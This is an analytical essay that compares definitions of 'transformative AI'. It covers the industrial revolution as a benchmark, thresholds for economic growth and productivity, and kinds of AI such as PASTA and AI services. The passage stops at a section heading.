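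Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the QWERTY keyboard to illustrate lock-in, in which a technology is so widespread that changing course becomes extremely difficult. Its inventors patented it for typewriters in 1878, and it has been the most common layout ever since, although many people believe that other layouts would be better. A typist can switch to another layout in a minute but cannot make schools, employers and manufacturers follow. The keyboard therefore passes the test of irreversibility, yet life today would be much the same if typewriter makers had chosen another layout. An irreversible change must also matter to be transformative.

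The keyboard raises a second difficulty, about the word "available". A government could order schools and manufacturers to adopt a new layout, and this might be no harder than changing a currency, but no government wants to. QWERTY is practically irreversible if we count only the will that people now have, and so are most other entrenched habits. But QWERTY is probably reversible if we count the will people could summon for a good reason.

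Whether people can undo a change also depends on their technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of inequality between nations caused by colonialism, which many people may have thought was irreversible. They suggest that sufficiently advanced AI could erase this inequality or make it worse. So a change might be practically irreversible for a century and then become reversible because of AI.

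The irreversibility condition excludes less than it seems to. Most successful technologies are practically irreversible because nobody wants to go back. For example, no group, however motivated, could return the world's banks to paper ledgers. Distinguishing a minor invention from a revolution therefore depends on the other parts of the scheme.

### Breadth, extremity and the three levels

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone first described transformative change along three dimensions. Generality is how many parts of life a change affects. Fundamentality is how basic those parts are to the way people live and work. Extremity is how large the change is over a short time. Their revised scheme has three levels and two dimensions, breadth and extremity.

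| Level | Kind of change the AI could bring about | Historical analogue | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, but mostly within one important domain | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms in warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity | Learning algorithms that guide employment and decisions in most sectors |
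| Radically transformative AI | Broad and also extreme, enough to break the long-run trends in human welfare | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | HLMI, or a large collection of specialised AI services that together do most work |

The AI examples come from the first version, which had only two named levels and treated one-sector change as a subdivision of the lower one. That version classed nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, alongside electricity, and treated nuclear weapons as one of its results. Where nuclear technology falls in the scheme therefore depends partly on whether we classify the underlying technology or the weapons.

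The middle level is called simply "transformative AI", which causes more confusion than anything else in the scheme. Open Philanthropy would not apply the term to AI whose impact only matched that of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write in their conclusion that it seems plausible for TAI to arrive over the next decade, possibly through larger language models. A reader who had learned the term from Karnofsky would take this as a forecast of a second industrial revolution within ten years, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean something like a second electrification.

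Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set a much lower bar than Karnofsky. They rely on the economist Robert Ayres, who counted five technological transformations, beginning in about 1770, 1825, 1860, 1930 and 1980. He associated them with, among other things, coal and steam, railways, electricity, synthetic materials and electronics, and the merger of computers with telecommunications. Such transformations have begun about once every fifty years. Only two events in the past 10,000 years meet Karnofsky's standard, and Ayres's first two transformations were only the opening phase of one of them, the Industrial Revolution.

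### Potential and actual effects

Karnofsky's definition refers to "potential future AI that precipitates" a transition. "Potential" means that people may never build such AI, but if they do, it counts only when it brings on the transition. In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's revised scheme, AI counts at each level if it has the *potential* to lead to the change. Their first version had defined both levels by the change that AI capabilities or products "lead to".

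The shift to potential impact lets policymakers consider what a system might do before it has done it, and the definition now covers systems that a company has built but not released. But the scheme doesn't specify how probable the impact must be. A system with a 60% chance of remaking the economy qualifies, and arguably so does one with a 1% chance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that claims about which systems belong at which level will be subjective and uncertain, and they call for a more rigorous method of judging them.

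Their own analogues don't fit the revised wording very well. They use nuclear weapons to illustrate the narrow level because the weapons' effects have so far mostly concerned war and diplomacy. But if we judged nuclear weapons by their potential, as we judge AI, they could hardly be narrow and would move to the top of the table, since a large nuclear war would affect nearly everyone's food, health and government for generations. If we instead judged AI by its actual effects so far, we could not classify any new system.

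### The internet and the permanent dictatorship

The internet is easier to classify. It reaches most sectors and has changed how people work, shop and meet. A government can shut it off for a week, but no country could do without it for long. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class it with electricity, below the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI with similar effects would therefore be transformative in their middle sense, well above the narrow level, but not in Karnofsky's sense.

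AI surveillance is much harder to classify. A government could combine cameras, phone records and software that reads every message to find dissidents before they organise. If this kept any opposition from ever forming again, the regime would become permanent. Dafoe calls this outcome "robust totalitarianism" and lists it as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The others are great-power war, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and competition that gradually erodes what people value.

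The levels depend on how broad the change is, so the case doesn't belong beside nuclear weapons just because each tool only recognises faces or sorts text and only the police would use them. A state that watches everybody affects what people say to their children, which jobs they can hold, what they may publish and whether they can leave. Those are most of the important aspects of life, so within that country the change belongs at least to the middle level.

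Whether a permanent dictatorship reaches the top level depends on how we measure extremity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone look for sharp breaks in measures of human progress, which in the first version include health, wealth, the energy people can use, technology and political freedom. A permanent dictatorship might show up only in political freedom, and its largest effect would not appear even there. If a country was already unfree, its level of freedom would stay flat for centuries when it might otherwise have risen. Looking for sharp breaks picks out the industrial revolution, but it would miss a change that keeps freedom from rising.

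The scheme also does not specify how much of the world has to change. A permanent tyranny over one small country would be a catastrophe for its people but would change little for most of humanity. If it covered a continent or the whole world, almost everyone would compare it with the industrial revolution, and it could meet Karnofsky's AI-centred technology condition. "Narrow" is therefore the wrong word for permanent tyranny, and a poor guide to how much it should worry anyone.

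The meaning of "potential" matters here too, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that whether mass surveillance becomes irreversible depends more on politics than on technology. The same cameras could make a dictatorship permanent in one country and be used only to catch shoplifters in another.

### Arguments over the height of the bar

One reason to lower the bar is to include people who doubt that AGI is possible or near, and who could otherwise ignore the subject. The strong sense partly avoids this problem because Karnofsky does not require AGI, but people who doubt AGI mostly doubt a second industrial revolution as well. Many of them would readily accept that AI could be as important as electricity, and a definition at that level gives them a reason to help plan for it. Dafoe similarly writes that a broader concept lets researchers contribute to, and learn from, a wider conversation,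 most of which does not concern revolutionary impacts.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think researchers neglect the middle of the range, mostly studying either the immediate effects of AI or the extreme possibility of human-level and superintelligent machines. Changes in between could arrive soon and do lasting damage. Workers displaced by electricity had decades to move into new jobs, but AI spreads through computers and networks that already exist, so employers might not have time to find new uses for people. AI of this middle kind could also make other dangers worse, such as biological or nuclear weapons, and work on aligning a superintelligence would not help much there.

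Their other argument is historical. The domestication of plants came before the wider transformation of the agricultural revolution, and steam power came before that of the industrial revolution. They infer that smaller transformations by AI will probably come before a radical one, giving some warning to anyone watching for them. In the first version they called a sudden leap to radically transformative AI "very unlikely". In the revision they are more cautious and mention that nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading to broader change. Dafoe adds that the first domesticated plants and steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people at the time.

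This last argument is a good reason to pay attention to small beginnings, but not to weaken the definition of "transformative", because an early steam engine also counts as transformative in the strong sense once we consider what it led to.

The main objection to a lower bar is that it admits almost any successful technology. Word processors, container ships and contraceptive pills all permanently changed something important, so an AI of similar importance would be transformative at the narrow level. Dafoe, who chose an intermediate bar, concedes that a broad concept may "take our eyes off the most important impacts". A category that included every useful invention would also not have helped Open Philanthropy choose between causes.

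Defenders can point out that the levels separate large changes from small ones for readers who know the scheme and use all three names. But two people with different thresholds for "transformative" can agree that "transformative AI is coming" while expecting entirely different events, and they may disagree once they discuss what to do.

The case for studying smaller changes seems to me strong, and the case for calling them "transformative AI" weak.

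Karnofsky had acknowledged the smaller changes without calling them transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already had separate names for the top and bottom levels of their scheme. If they had called the middle level "broadly transformative", they would have kept the scheme's benefits and avoided most of the confusion.

### Definitions that combine both senses

Later writers have often combined the idea of irreversible change from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone with the scale of change from Karnofsky. A 2022 definition from research on long-term AI governance requires extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term course. It covers disruption comparable to the industrial revolution as well as potential existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. AI that could cause human extinction would therefore qualify even if it never raised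 output or changed anyone's job.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, proposed in 2024 that AI is transformative if it brings about "significant, irreversible changes" that are wide enough to affect the whole of society. This resembles Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, except that the AI has to cause the changes rather than just have the potential to, and the changes have to reach all of society instead of most of its important aspects. But the group also says that it uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. Electricity caused significant, irreversible changes to every part of industrial society, so an AI with similar effects would meet the definition but fall short of the benchmarks.

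Convergence Analysis uses ability as the sign that TAI has arrived, suggesting that AI could transform society when it "automates a large fraction of current tasks". How large a fraction is unclear, and two sources the group cites suggest very different amounts of automation. Ben Garfinkel reserves the term "revolutionary technology" for the few general-purpose technologies that support an especially fundamental change in economic production, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine, and he suggests near-complete automation as the mark of an AI revolution. Morris and colleagues, who devised the DeepMind grading scheme, thought rapid social change might begin with "competent" AGI, a general system that outperforms at least half of skilled adults.

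Convergence Analysis separates the date when developers build TAI from the date when it transforms society, and expects the gap to be short, perhaps months or a couple of years. Its evidence is that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. This is weak evidence, because reorganising a hospital or a factory around AI takes much longer than trying a free chatbot.

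The group also quotes a definition from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which deals better with the gap between building AI and using it. Epoch's definition covers AI that would "precipitate" a change on the scale of the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". This keeps Karnofsky's threshold and his verb, "precipitate", but the condition "if deployed widely" means that a system can count even if its owner never releases it. The definition is also stricter than one based on "potential", because wide use must lead to the change, not merely make it possible. Forecasters still have to imagine the deployment, including how quickly firms would reorganise and whether governments would let them.

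## The industrial revolution as a measure of change

The strong sense of "transformative" compares AI's effects with those of the industrial revolution, so applying it requires knowing what the revolution changed and by how much. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, puts the resulting rise in living standards in advanced economies at about twentyfold. The revolution also made economies grow faster, and both changes happened slowly, over more than a century. AI could match the revolution in its gains in living standards, its effect on growth, or its pace without matching it in the other two, and most attempts to make the comparison exact consider only one of the three.

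### Six measures of well-being and power

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* compares human well-being before and after the revolution and looks for other events of similar size in recorded history. Muehlhauser published it in 2017 as a personal project, not as Open Philanthropy's view. He listed things that make a life go well, including happiness, health, wealth, freedom and good relationships, and searched for estimates going back to 1000 BCE. He found nothing usable for happiness or relationships, which researchers have measured only recently, and was left with six measures.

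| Measure | What it stands for | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Health | Between 25 and 30 years | About 36 years higher by 2000 |
| Output (GDP) per head, in 1990 dollars | Wealth | Between 90 and 200 | 6,539 in 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Wealth | Nearly everyone | A falling share |
| Energy each person uses, as food, fuel and materials | Power to get things done | A very slow rise | A steep rise from just after 1800 |
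| War-making capacity | Technological power | Small differences between eras | A rise that dwarfs all earlier differences |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Almost nobody (0.69% in 1800) | A steep rise |

Muehlhauser's list of good things includes war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology in general, because a country that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and because historians have unusually good records of war. The war-making scores and the energy figures both come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the leading regions of the West and the East.

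All six measures change little for almost three thousand years, then change sharply soon after 1800. Muehlhauser stresses that they could have risen and fallen independently, but they all changed at about the same time.

He then added major catastrophes to the chart. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5%, the First World War and the flu pandemic that followed it about 4.1% together, and the Second World War 2.9%. As far as he could tell, none of them changed the long-run direction of any measure. Life expectancy soon returned to its old level after each disaster, and the Second World War appears only as a small kink in the curve of world population. In a shorter companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he summed up recorded history: "Everything was awful for a very long time,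 and then the industrial revolution happened."

In his 2019 note, Muehlhauser used the chart to explain why people misread Open Philanthropy's definition. Many had heard that AI and other new technologies would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like the same claim. But the second and third revolutions in that count are usually electricity and computers, and on his chart both are far smaller than the transition that followed the first. Coefficient Giving keeps the note on its website, with an editor's warning that some of the content may be outdated.

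Even excellent inventions can change the world far less than the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less elsewhere. Life expectancy has risen by more than twelve times that since the industrial revolution. The hypothetical laboratory machine described earlier would have to do much more than cure cancer to meet this standard.

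### How far to trust the charts

Charts of this kind can mislead because steady growth also looks like a sudden turn on a linear vertical axis. An economy that had doubled every 300 years since 1000 BCE would be about a thousand times larger by 2000 CE, but half of the increase would fall in the last 300 years, so the line would look flat for most of the period and then rise steeply. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, accepted the size of the improvement but questioned the sharpness of the turn. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line, so an upward bend shows that growth sped up. Muehlhauser reports that a sharp jump between about 1800 and 1870 remains on such a chart, so the turn is real if the underlying estimates are roughly right.

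Those estimates are the larger worry. Muehlhauser's democracy data start in 1800, and he assumes zero before then. He thinks slavery would be a better measure of freedom and suspects it did not follow the other curves until about 1900, but he could not collect enough data to plot it. He also doubts that happiness improved as dramatically as the rest. *The Pursuit of Well-Being*, a scholarly discussion of such measures, warns that the evidence we want about the past may not exist, and that measures of material wealth alone often mislead.

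Muehlhauser also assumes that the industrial revolution caused the bend, though he admits that this is "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. The cause matters less for his purpose, measuring the size of the change, than for a definition that requires AI to cause such a change.

The charts also omit Karnofsky's other standard, the agricultural revolution, which mostly happened before recorded history. The two revolutions may have had opposite effects on the people who lived through them. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that farming noticeably lowered the quality of life and put more people under strict hierarchies and even slavery. Farming still allowed far larger and more organised societies. So AI that changed how humanity lives and governs itself but left most people worse off could be comparable to the agricultural revolution and look like a disaster on Muehlhauser's six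 measures.

### A slow revolution

Historians usually date the British industrial revolution to about 1760–1830, but people alive then would have struggled to notice it in their own lives. According to the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, living standards stagnated and even fell somewhat in the second half of the eighteenth century. GDP per head then rose by 32% between 1800 and 1850, or less than 0.6% a year, which is slow by modern standards.

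Even the benefits are disputed. A broader measure of welfare built by the economic historians Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong rose by 39% over the same fifty years. Gallardo-Albarrán nevertheless cautioned, in an LSE (2022) blog post, that higher incomes did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, went much further, writing of the revolution's "truly catastrophic nature". AIER's *The Great Enrichment Was Enriching from the Start* argues against his verdict.

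Growth also built up slowly in the rest of the world. Muehlhauser's figures for world GDP per head, which come from the economist Brad DeLong, imply the following average growth rates.

| Period | World GDP per head (1990 dollars) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | About 200 to 300 | 0.8% |
| 1850–1900 | 300 to 679 | 1.6% |
| 1900–2000 | 679 to 6,539 | 2.3% |

About 92% of the increase since 1800 came after 1900, some seventy years after the industrial revolution is usually said to have ended. Electricity, the combustion engine, vaccines and eventually computers contributed to it. Measuring AI against the whole increase would therefore compare one technology with two centuries of inventions. If the standard is instead what the first fifty years achieved, AI would only have to raise incomes by about a third, as happened in Britain, and ordinary growth of 2% a year does that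 in fourteen years.

Historians dispute what caused the industrial revolution, but Muehlhauser notes that they seem to agree it needed several causes at once. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in antiquity, and an unknown Greek inventor built a geared computer, yet the ancient world did not industrialise. AI might similarly need cheap energy, capable robots or new laws before it could be transformative, and it would then be only one of several causes of the change.

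People living through the industrial revolution could not have said when it began. In 1798, nearly four decades into the period historians now assign to it, Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep most people poor. The term "industrial revolution" entered general English use only in the 1880s, after lectures by the historian Arnold Toynbee. If AI's transformation were similar, people could argue for decades over whether it had started.

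### Growth ten times faster

Cotra needed a more exact definition for her forecast than a historical comparison. She told Filan that she treats AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Her written version of the test assumes that the software is widely used and that using it is profitable.

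If an economy doubles in T years and grows at a yearly rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 25 years gives growth of 2.8% a year, and a tenth of that doubling time, 2.5 years, gives 32%. Multiplying the yearly rate by ten instead gives 28%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.8 years. Both 32% and 28% express "ten times faster". They differ because growth compounds, and at these speeds output added early in a year already contributes to further growth later that year.

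Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could cause explosive growth uses the round figure of 30% annual growth in world output. The choice of baseline matters much more than small differences between such figures. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* discusses growth at about ten times the rates common in today's *frontier* economies, the richest and most technologically advanced ones. These grow more slowly than the world as a whole, because poorer countries are catching up. If the frontier rate is 2%, ten times that is only 20%.

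| Threshold | Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth, for comparison | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 |
| Ten times a frontier rate of 2% | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| Ten times the world rate | 28% | 2.8 years | 11.8 |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| Cotra's doubling time | 32% | 2.5 years | 16 |

The transition Cotra describes would bring 32% growth in one year, which happens to be how much British GDP per head rose between 1800 and 1850.

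Her "ten times faster" threshold therefore requires a much quicker shift to a new growth rate than the industrial revolution brought, but a smaller increase in the rate. If world GDP per head rose from 90 to 200 dollars in the 2,800 years before 1800, it grew by about 0.03% a year, and the twentieth-century rate was roughly eighty times that. The early figures are too uncertain for the exact multiple to mean much, but the industrial revolution evidently raised growth per head by far more than ten times, over several generations.

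### What economists mean by the term

The economist Korinek divides history by which resource was scarce. Before industrialisation it was land, which limited how many people a society could feed. Machines and better technology then made human labour the scarce resource, so wages rose. AI that could do human work would end this scarcity, because firms could build more of it whenever they needed more labour. On this view, AI is comparable to the industrial revolution if it changes which resource limits the economy, whatever growth rate follows.

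*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) turns this idea into a condition. In most industries today, machines and workers are complements. A haulage firm that buys ten more lorries but hires no drivers moves no more freight. Growth therefore depends on making each worker more productive, and worker productivity in developed countries has risen about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. The September 2025 revision defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital (machines, buildings and software) a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. If the lorries drove themselves, the firm could keep growing by spending its earnings on more lorries.

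The simplest form of their model assumes perfect substitution:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the fixed number of workers, and A and B are the productivity of each machine and each worker. A can also be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose that workers produce 100 units and machines 50, so that labour earns two-thirds of all income. Once there are enough machines to produce 900 units, labour earns 10%, even if every worker produces as much as before. Output can keep growing as long as machines build more machines. Trammell and Korinek expect a radical rise in growth under almost any standard assumptions, but this is a result of their model; the definition contains no growth rate.

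Industrial countries have long had a steady growth rate of output per head and a steady share of income going to labour. In the paper's earlier abstract, Trammell and Korinek called AI transformative if it broke "one or both" of these patterns. AI that halved labour's share and left growth at 2% would meet this test but fail every threshold in the table above. In principle, growth could also take off while labour kept its share. The revised paper describes such an economy, but the result depends on a very particular assumption about how firms produce consumer goods.

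*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a numerical threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, transformative AI increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times the historical averages. Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity, the usual version, counts only hours of work as input, while total factor productivity also counts capital, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). RAND describes total factor productivity as the residual, the growth left over after accounting for extra hours and capital, and as the best available proxy for technological progress.

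This bar is far below Cotra's. If total factor productivity has grown by 1% a year, AI must raise the rate to between 3% and 5%. In the standard textbook model, where capital earns a third of income and accumulates in step with output, output per worker grows one and a half times as fast as total factor productivity. It would therefore grow by 4.5% to 7.5% a year, doubling output every 10 to 16 years, which is slower than China's growth over three decades.

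The period used for the "historical averages" also needs to be specified. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence actually increase human productivity?* (2023) notes that American labour productivity grew by over 3% a year from the Second World War until the early 1970s, then slowed sharply, recovered in the 1990s and slowed again in the early 2000s. The same difficulty applies to total factor productivity. Tripling a 3% rate gives 9%, while tripling a 1.5% rate gives 4.5%. In EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) discusses a sustained rise in growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, which he considers substantial, since it would make GDP per head 7% higher after a decade, but "hardly unprecedented". That rate is about half the 4.5% that a threefold increase would require.

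Defining the term by total factor productivity could also exclude AI that causes explosive growth. In the simple model above, suppose that A and B stay fixed after the machines arrive. Output may grow at 30% a year, but all of the growth comes from the extra machines, so total factor productivity does not grow. AI that meets Trammell and Korinek's condition in the most dramatic way could therefore, after the initial jump, fail the test that Korinek proposed with Brynjolfsson and Agrawal. In practice the machines would probably keep improving, and total factor productivity would rise with them.

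Some economists define transformative AI by its abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and existential risk, uses the term for algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people and that would automate all human labour if firms adopted them. It presents growth of 20–30% a year, the historical rate for computing power, as a possible result. For a conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In their introduction to the conference volume, they describe this as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in almost every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. In their research agenda, the three economists defined transformative AI by its effect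 instead.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use productivity more loosely. They treat a pervasive rise in it as one key indicator of their middle level, change on the scale of electricity, but set no figure. Even economists' scenarios for transformative AI can fall short of a tenfold acceleration in growth. Korinek reports simulations, made with Donghyun Suh, in which transformative AI expands American output a little more than tenfold in 20 years, an average of about 12% a year. Cotra's doubling time would produce a 256-fold expansion over the same period.

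### What growth leaves out

A growth threshold would miss AI catastrophes that shrink the economy. AI that helped a terrorist group kill a billion people would reduce world output, and human extinction would end it. Both outcomes are among the reasons Open Philanthropy came to care about transformative AI. Output per head is no better a measure, since it can rise after a disaster. Wages rose in much of western Europe after the Black Death because workers had become scarce.

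Muehlhauser's measures work better because they can fall as well as rise. He counts as transformative a hypothetical "reverse industrial revolution" that would return human well-being to its pre-industrial level within a century or two, which has never happened in recorded history. He guesses, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he would start to worry seriously about such a reversal if about 15% of humanity died within three decades, roughly four times the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 flu.

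Muehlhauser adds that global authoritarian rule could bend the curves far enough without killing people on that scale. But the economy under a permanent world dictatorship could still grow by an ordinary 2% or 3% a year, so a test based on economic growth would not detect the change. The regime might even prefer slow growth because it creates fewer newly rich rivals.

GDP counts what people pay for. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of a chapter in the same conference volume, Diane Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP systematically misses free digital products and improvements in the quality of personalised services. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, gives a medical example. When a drug's patent expires, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and its contribution to measured GDP collapses, although patients benefit as much as before. AI that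 discovered a hundred cheap cures could therefore transform health but barely raise measured GDP. Life expectancy would reflect the change, which is a reason to use several measures, as Muehlhauser did.

Measured growth can also lag behind a change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganisation and training, which statistics mostly don't count as investment, and the measured gains arrive later. Growth might therefore look weak while AI was becoming entrenched.

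**New goods.** *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) describes a more surprising failure, which would occur even if statisticians recorded every purchase perfectly. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Suppose that output of everything we now buy has been growing by 2% a year and that automation raises this to 30%. Suppose also that people soon spend 99% of their money on an attractive new product whose supply can grow by only 1% a year. GDP growth is then 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.3%, which is slower than before, even though the economy has become much better at making the old goods.

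Trammell's example ends with growth of 1.5% a year. He sets it up so that the familiar complaint about GDP, that it ignores the benefit to buyers when a new product sells for less than they would have paid, does not apply. The example is extreme, and nobody knows whether the products of an automated economy would behave this way, but it shows that ten times the productive power need not mean ten times the growth.

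### A dispute over software and growth

Karnofsky faced several of these objections at once in 2021, when a reader of his essay series on forecasting transformative AI left a long comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader started with the comparison to the industrial revolution. The world economy almost tripled from about 1760 to 1840, but it became about 30 times larger from 1940 to 2020, the age of the computer, when one superpower also fell and another rose. Software was necessary for this growth, so the reader suggested that existing software had perhaps already brought on a transition as large as the industrial revolution.

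This is a fair challenge to Definition #1 as written, but it compares how much the economy grew in each period, not how much growth changed from what came before. The reader's figures imply average growth of about 1.4% a year in the first period and 4.3% in the second. The industrial revolution stands out despite its lower rate because living standards had barely grown for thousands of years before it and have grown ever since. Computers arrived when the economy was already growing quickly. However, neither of Karnofsky's definitions specifies that the *rate* of growth must change, so excluding computers for this reason would require adding that condition.

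The tenfold test does specify it, and the reader objected to that as well. The reader asked whether software would count as transformative if growth rose tenfold and software was one of several things essential to that growth, but its share of the economy stayed the same. This is a realistic case, since important technologies often remain a small part of measured GDP. The Gulf Times article reports that telecoms' share of American GDP hardly changed while phones took over navigation, photography and much else. When an essential input is cheap, its share of spending gives little idea of what would happen without it.

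The reader's main complaint was that the tenfold test excludes much of what worries people about AI. World growth could fall to 1% a year for 150 years, leaving the economy only about four and a half times larger, and humanity could still end up with AI that permanently locked in humanity's values, perhaps the wrong ones.

In his reply, Karnofsky agreed that the term was "quite vague" and unsuitable to hand to professional forecasters. He still thought it pointed at something important, and he had not seen a better way of pointing at it. He preferred Cotra's version, and noted that her footnote allowed that AI could be transformative without causing the growth she described. The reader was not satisfied, and asked why Karnofsky's series had set out to forecast the year transformative AI would arrive if the concept was too loose for a forecast that could later be judged right or wrong.

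The footnote addresses the complaint about exclusion, but it removes much of the precision that the growth rate gave the definition. Growth of 30% a year becomes sufficient but not necessary to show that AI has transformed the world. People must then judge the slow dictatorship, the cheap cures and the engineered pandemic case by case, as under Definition #1. The growth figure remains useful where AI makes the world rich very quickly, which is also the easiest kind of transformation to notice.

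## Transformative AI without general ability

A growth rate of 30% a year could come from AI with almost any mix of abilities. Effect-based definitions therefore leave open whether a second industrial revolution requires AGI. The hypothetical laboratory machine probably would not cause one just by speeding up medicine, but a somewhat broader machine or a collection of narrow ones might.

### From one kind of work to all of them

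Several proposed kinds of AI fall between the laboratory machine and AGI. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that advanced AI might consist of many separate services. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others build new services on request. Each would do a limited job, so no single program would need to understand everything or pursue long-term plans of its own.

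Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* focuses on what he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". This is demanding, because researchers choose problems, run laboratories, manage colleagues and work out how to manufacture what they invent. But PASTA needs only the abilities that science and technology require, so it could be very bad at comforting a child or running a restaurant. The definition doesn't specify how much faster progress must become.

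PASTA can be one system or a collection. Karnofsky expected different AIs to learn different roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, with "manager" AIs assigning the work and "judge" AIs checking papers for errors and originality. Nobody would have to plan the whole collection. Companies would build each system for its own market until some set of them could do everything in research that once required a person.

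Ajeya Cotra needed something whose training cost she could estimate, so she forecast a *transformative model*, a single trained model whose many copies, used everywhere, would cause a revolution-scale transition. She told Filan that it had to be general-purpose but not necessarily "full blown AGI", and that it could be far better than people at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere. She started from the *virtual professional* (in the interview, a "virtual human"), which can do the range of work a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She called this "sufficient if not quite necessary", but she thought a model far less capable than a human in many respects would not be enough.

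Her estimate of the model's size suggests how much generality she thought it could do without. She started with a tenth of the brain's computing power, because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. She then multiplied by a hundred, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, which gave a model with ten times the brain's computing power.

| Kind of AI | What it must be able to do | What it may lack |
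|---|---|---|
| Narrow task-complete system | Every step of one kind of work | Nearly everything else |
| AI services | Many limited jobs, each done by a separate system | Any single system with broad ability |
| PASTA | All the human work needed to speed up science and technology | Abilities that research does not use |
| Transformative model | Enough, when widely copied, to cause a revolution-scale transition | Some human abilities |
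| Virtual professional | The work people can do remotely | Physical skills |
| AGI | Roughly any intellectual task a human can do | Physical skills, on most definitions |

The table runs roughly from narrow to broad, but AI services have no clear place in it because the term describes how developers divide up abilities, not how many abilities there are. A large enough set of services could do the work of PASTA, or all the work people do. A set that matches the full range of human cognitive work is an *AGI-equivalent system*, even if no single service is general. So the claim that no single AI has to be general is much weaker than the claim that all the world's AI could collectively lack many human abilities and still cause a revolution.

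The argument for the more ambitious claim has three premises:

1. A few activities, above all research, drive change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
2. AI can automate those activities without general ability.
3. The work that AI leaves to people does not hold back the rest.

### Research as the driver of change

Karnofsky observed in 2016 that both earlier revolutions seemed to come largely from the discovery and spread of new technologies. In a later essay, he wrote that computers help with innovation, but people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. He argued that PASTA would remove this limit because its owners could copy it. More AI researchers would produce more ideas, including cheaper ways to run AI researchers, and the pace of invention would keep rising.

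The starting point could be an even narrower AI that can do only AI research. Suppose human researchers would need twenty more years to build an AI scientist, and this narrower AI makes them five times faster. The AI scientist would then arrive in four years and automate the other sciences. By May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026) described AI as good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems.

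History gives less reason to expect that automating research alone would transform the economy. The ancient world had a steam engine and did not industrialise, and Britain's inventions took decades to raise incomes much. Many new designs could similarly go unused until there were factories, buyers and permits for them. Machines also already do almost all the calculation that scientists once did by hand, along with much of the drawing and measuring, and growth did not explode. A reasonable reply is that people still had to do the rest, which limited the speed-up, but then the case for research as a driver depends on automating nearly all of it.

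AI could also transform the economy without speeding up research. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, output grows explosively because machines build more machines, without any new inventions. This requires AI that can do a great deal of ordinary work. Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI, listed automated science, which would speed up technology, separately from AGI, which would change how the economy functions. Breadth matters much more if the change has to come through ordinary work than if it comes through research.

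### Whether research needs general ability

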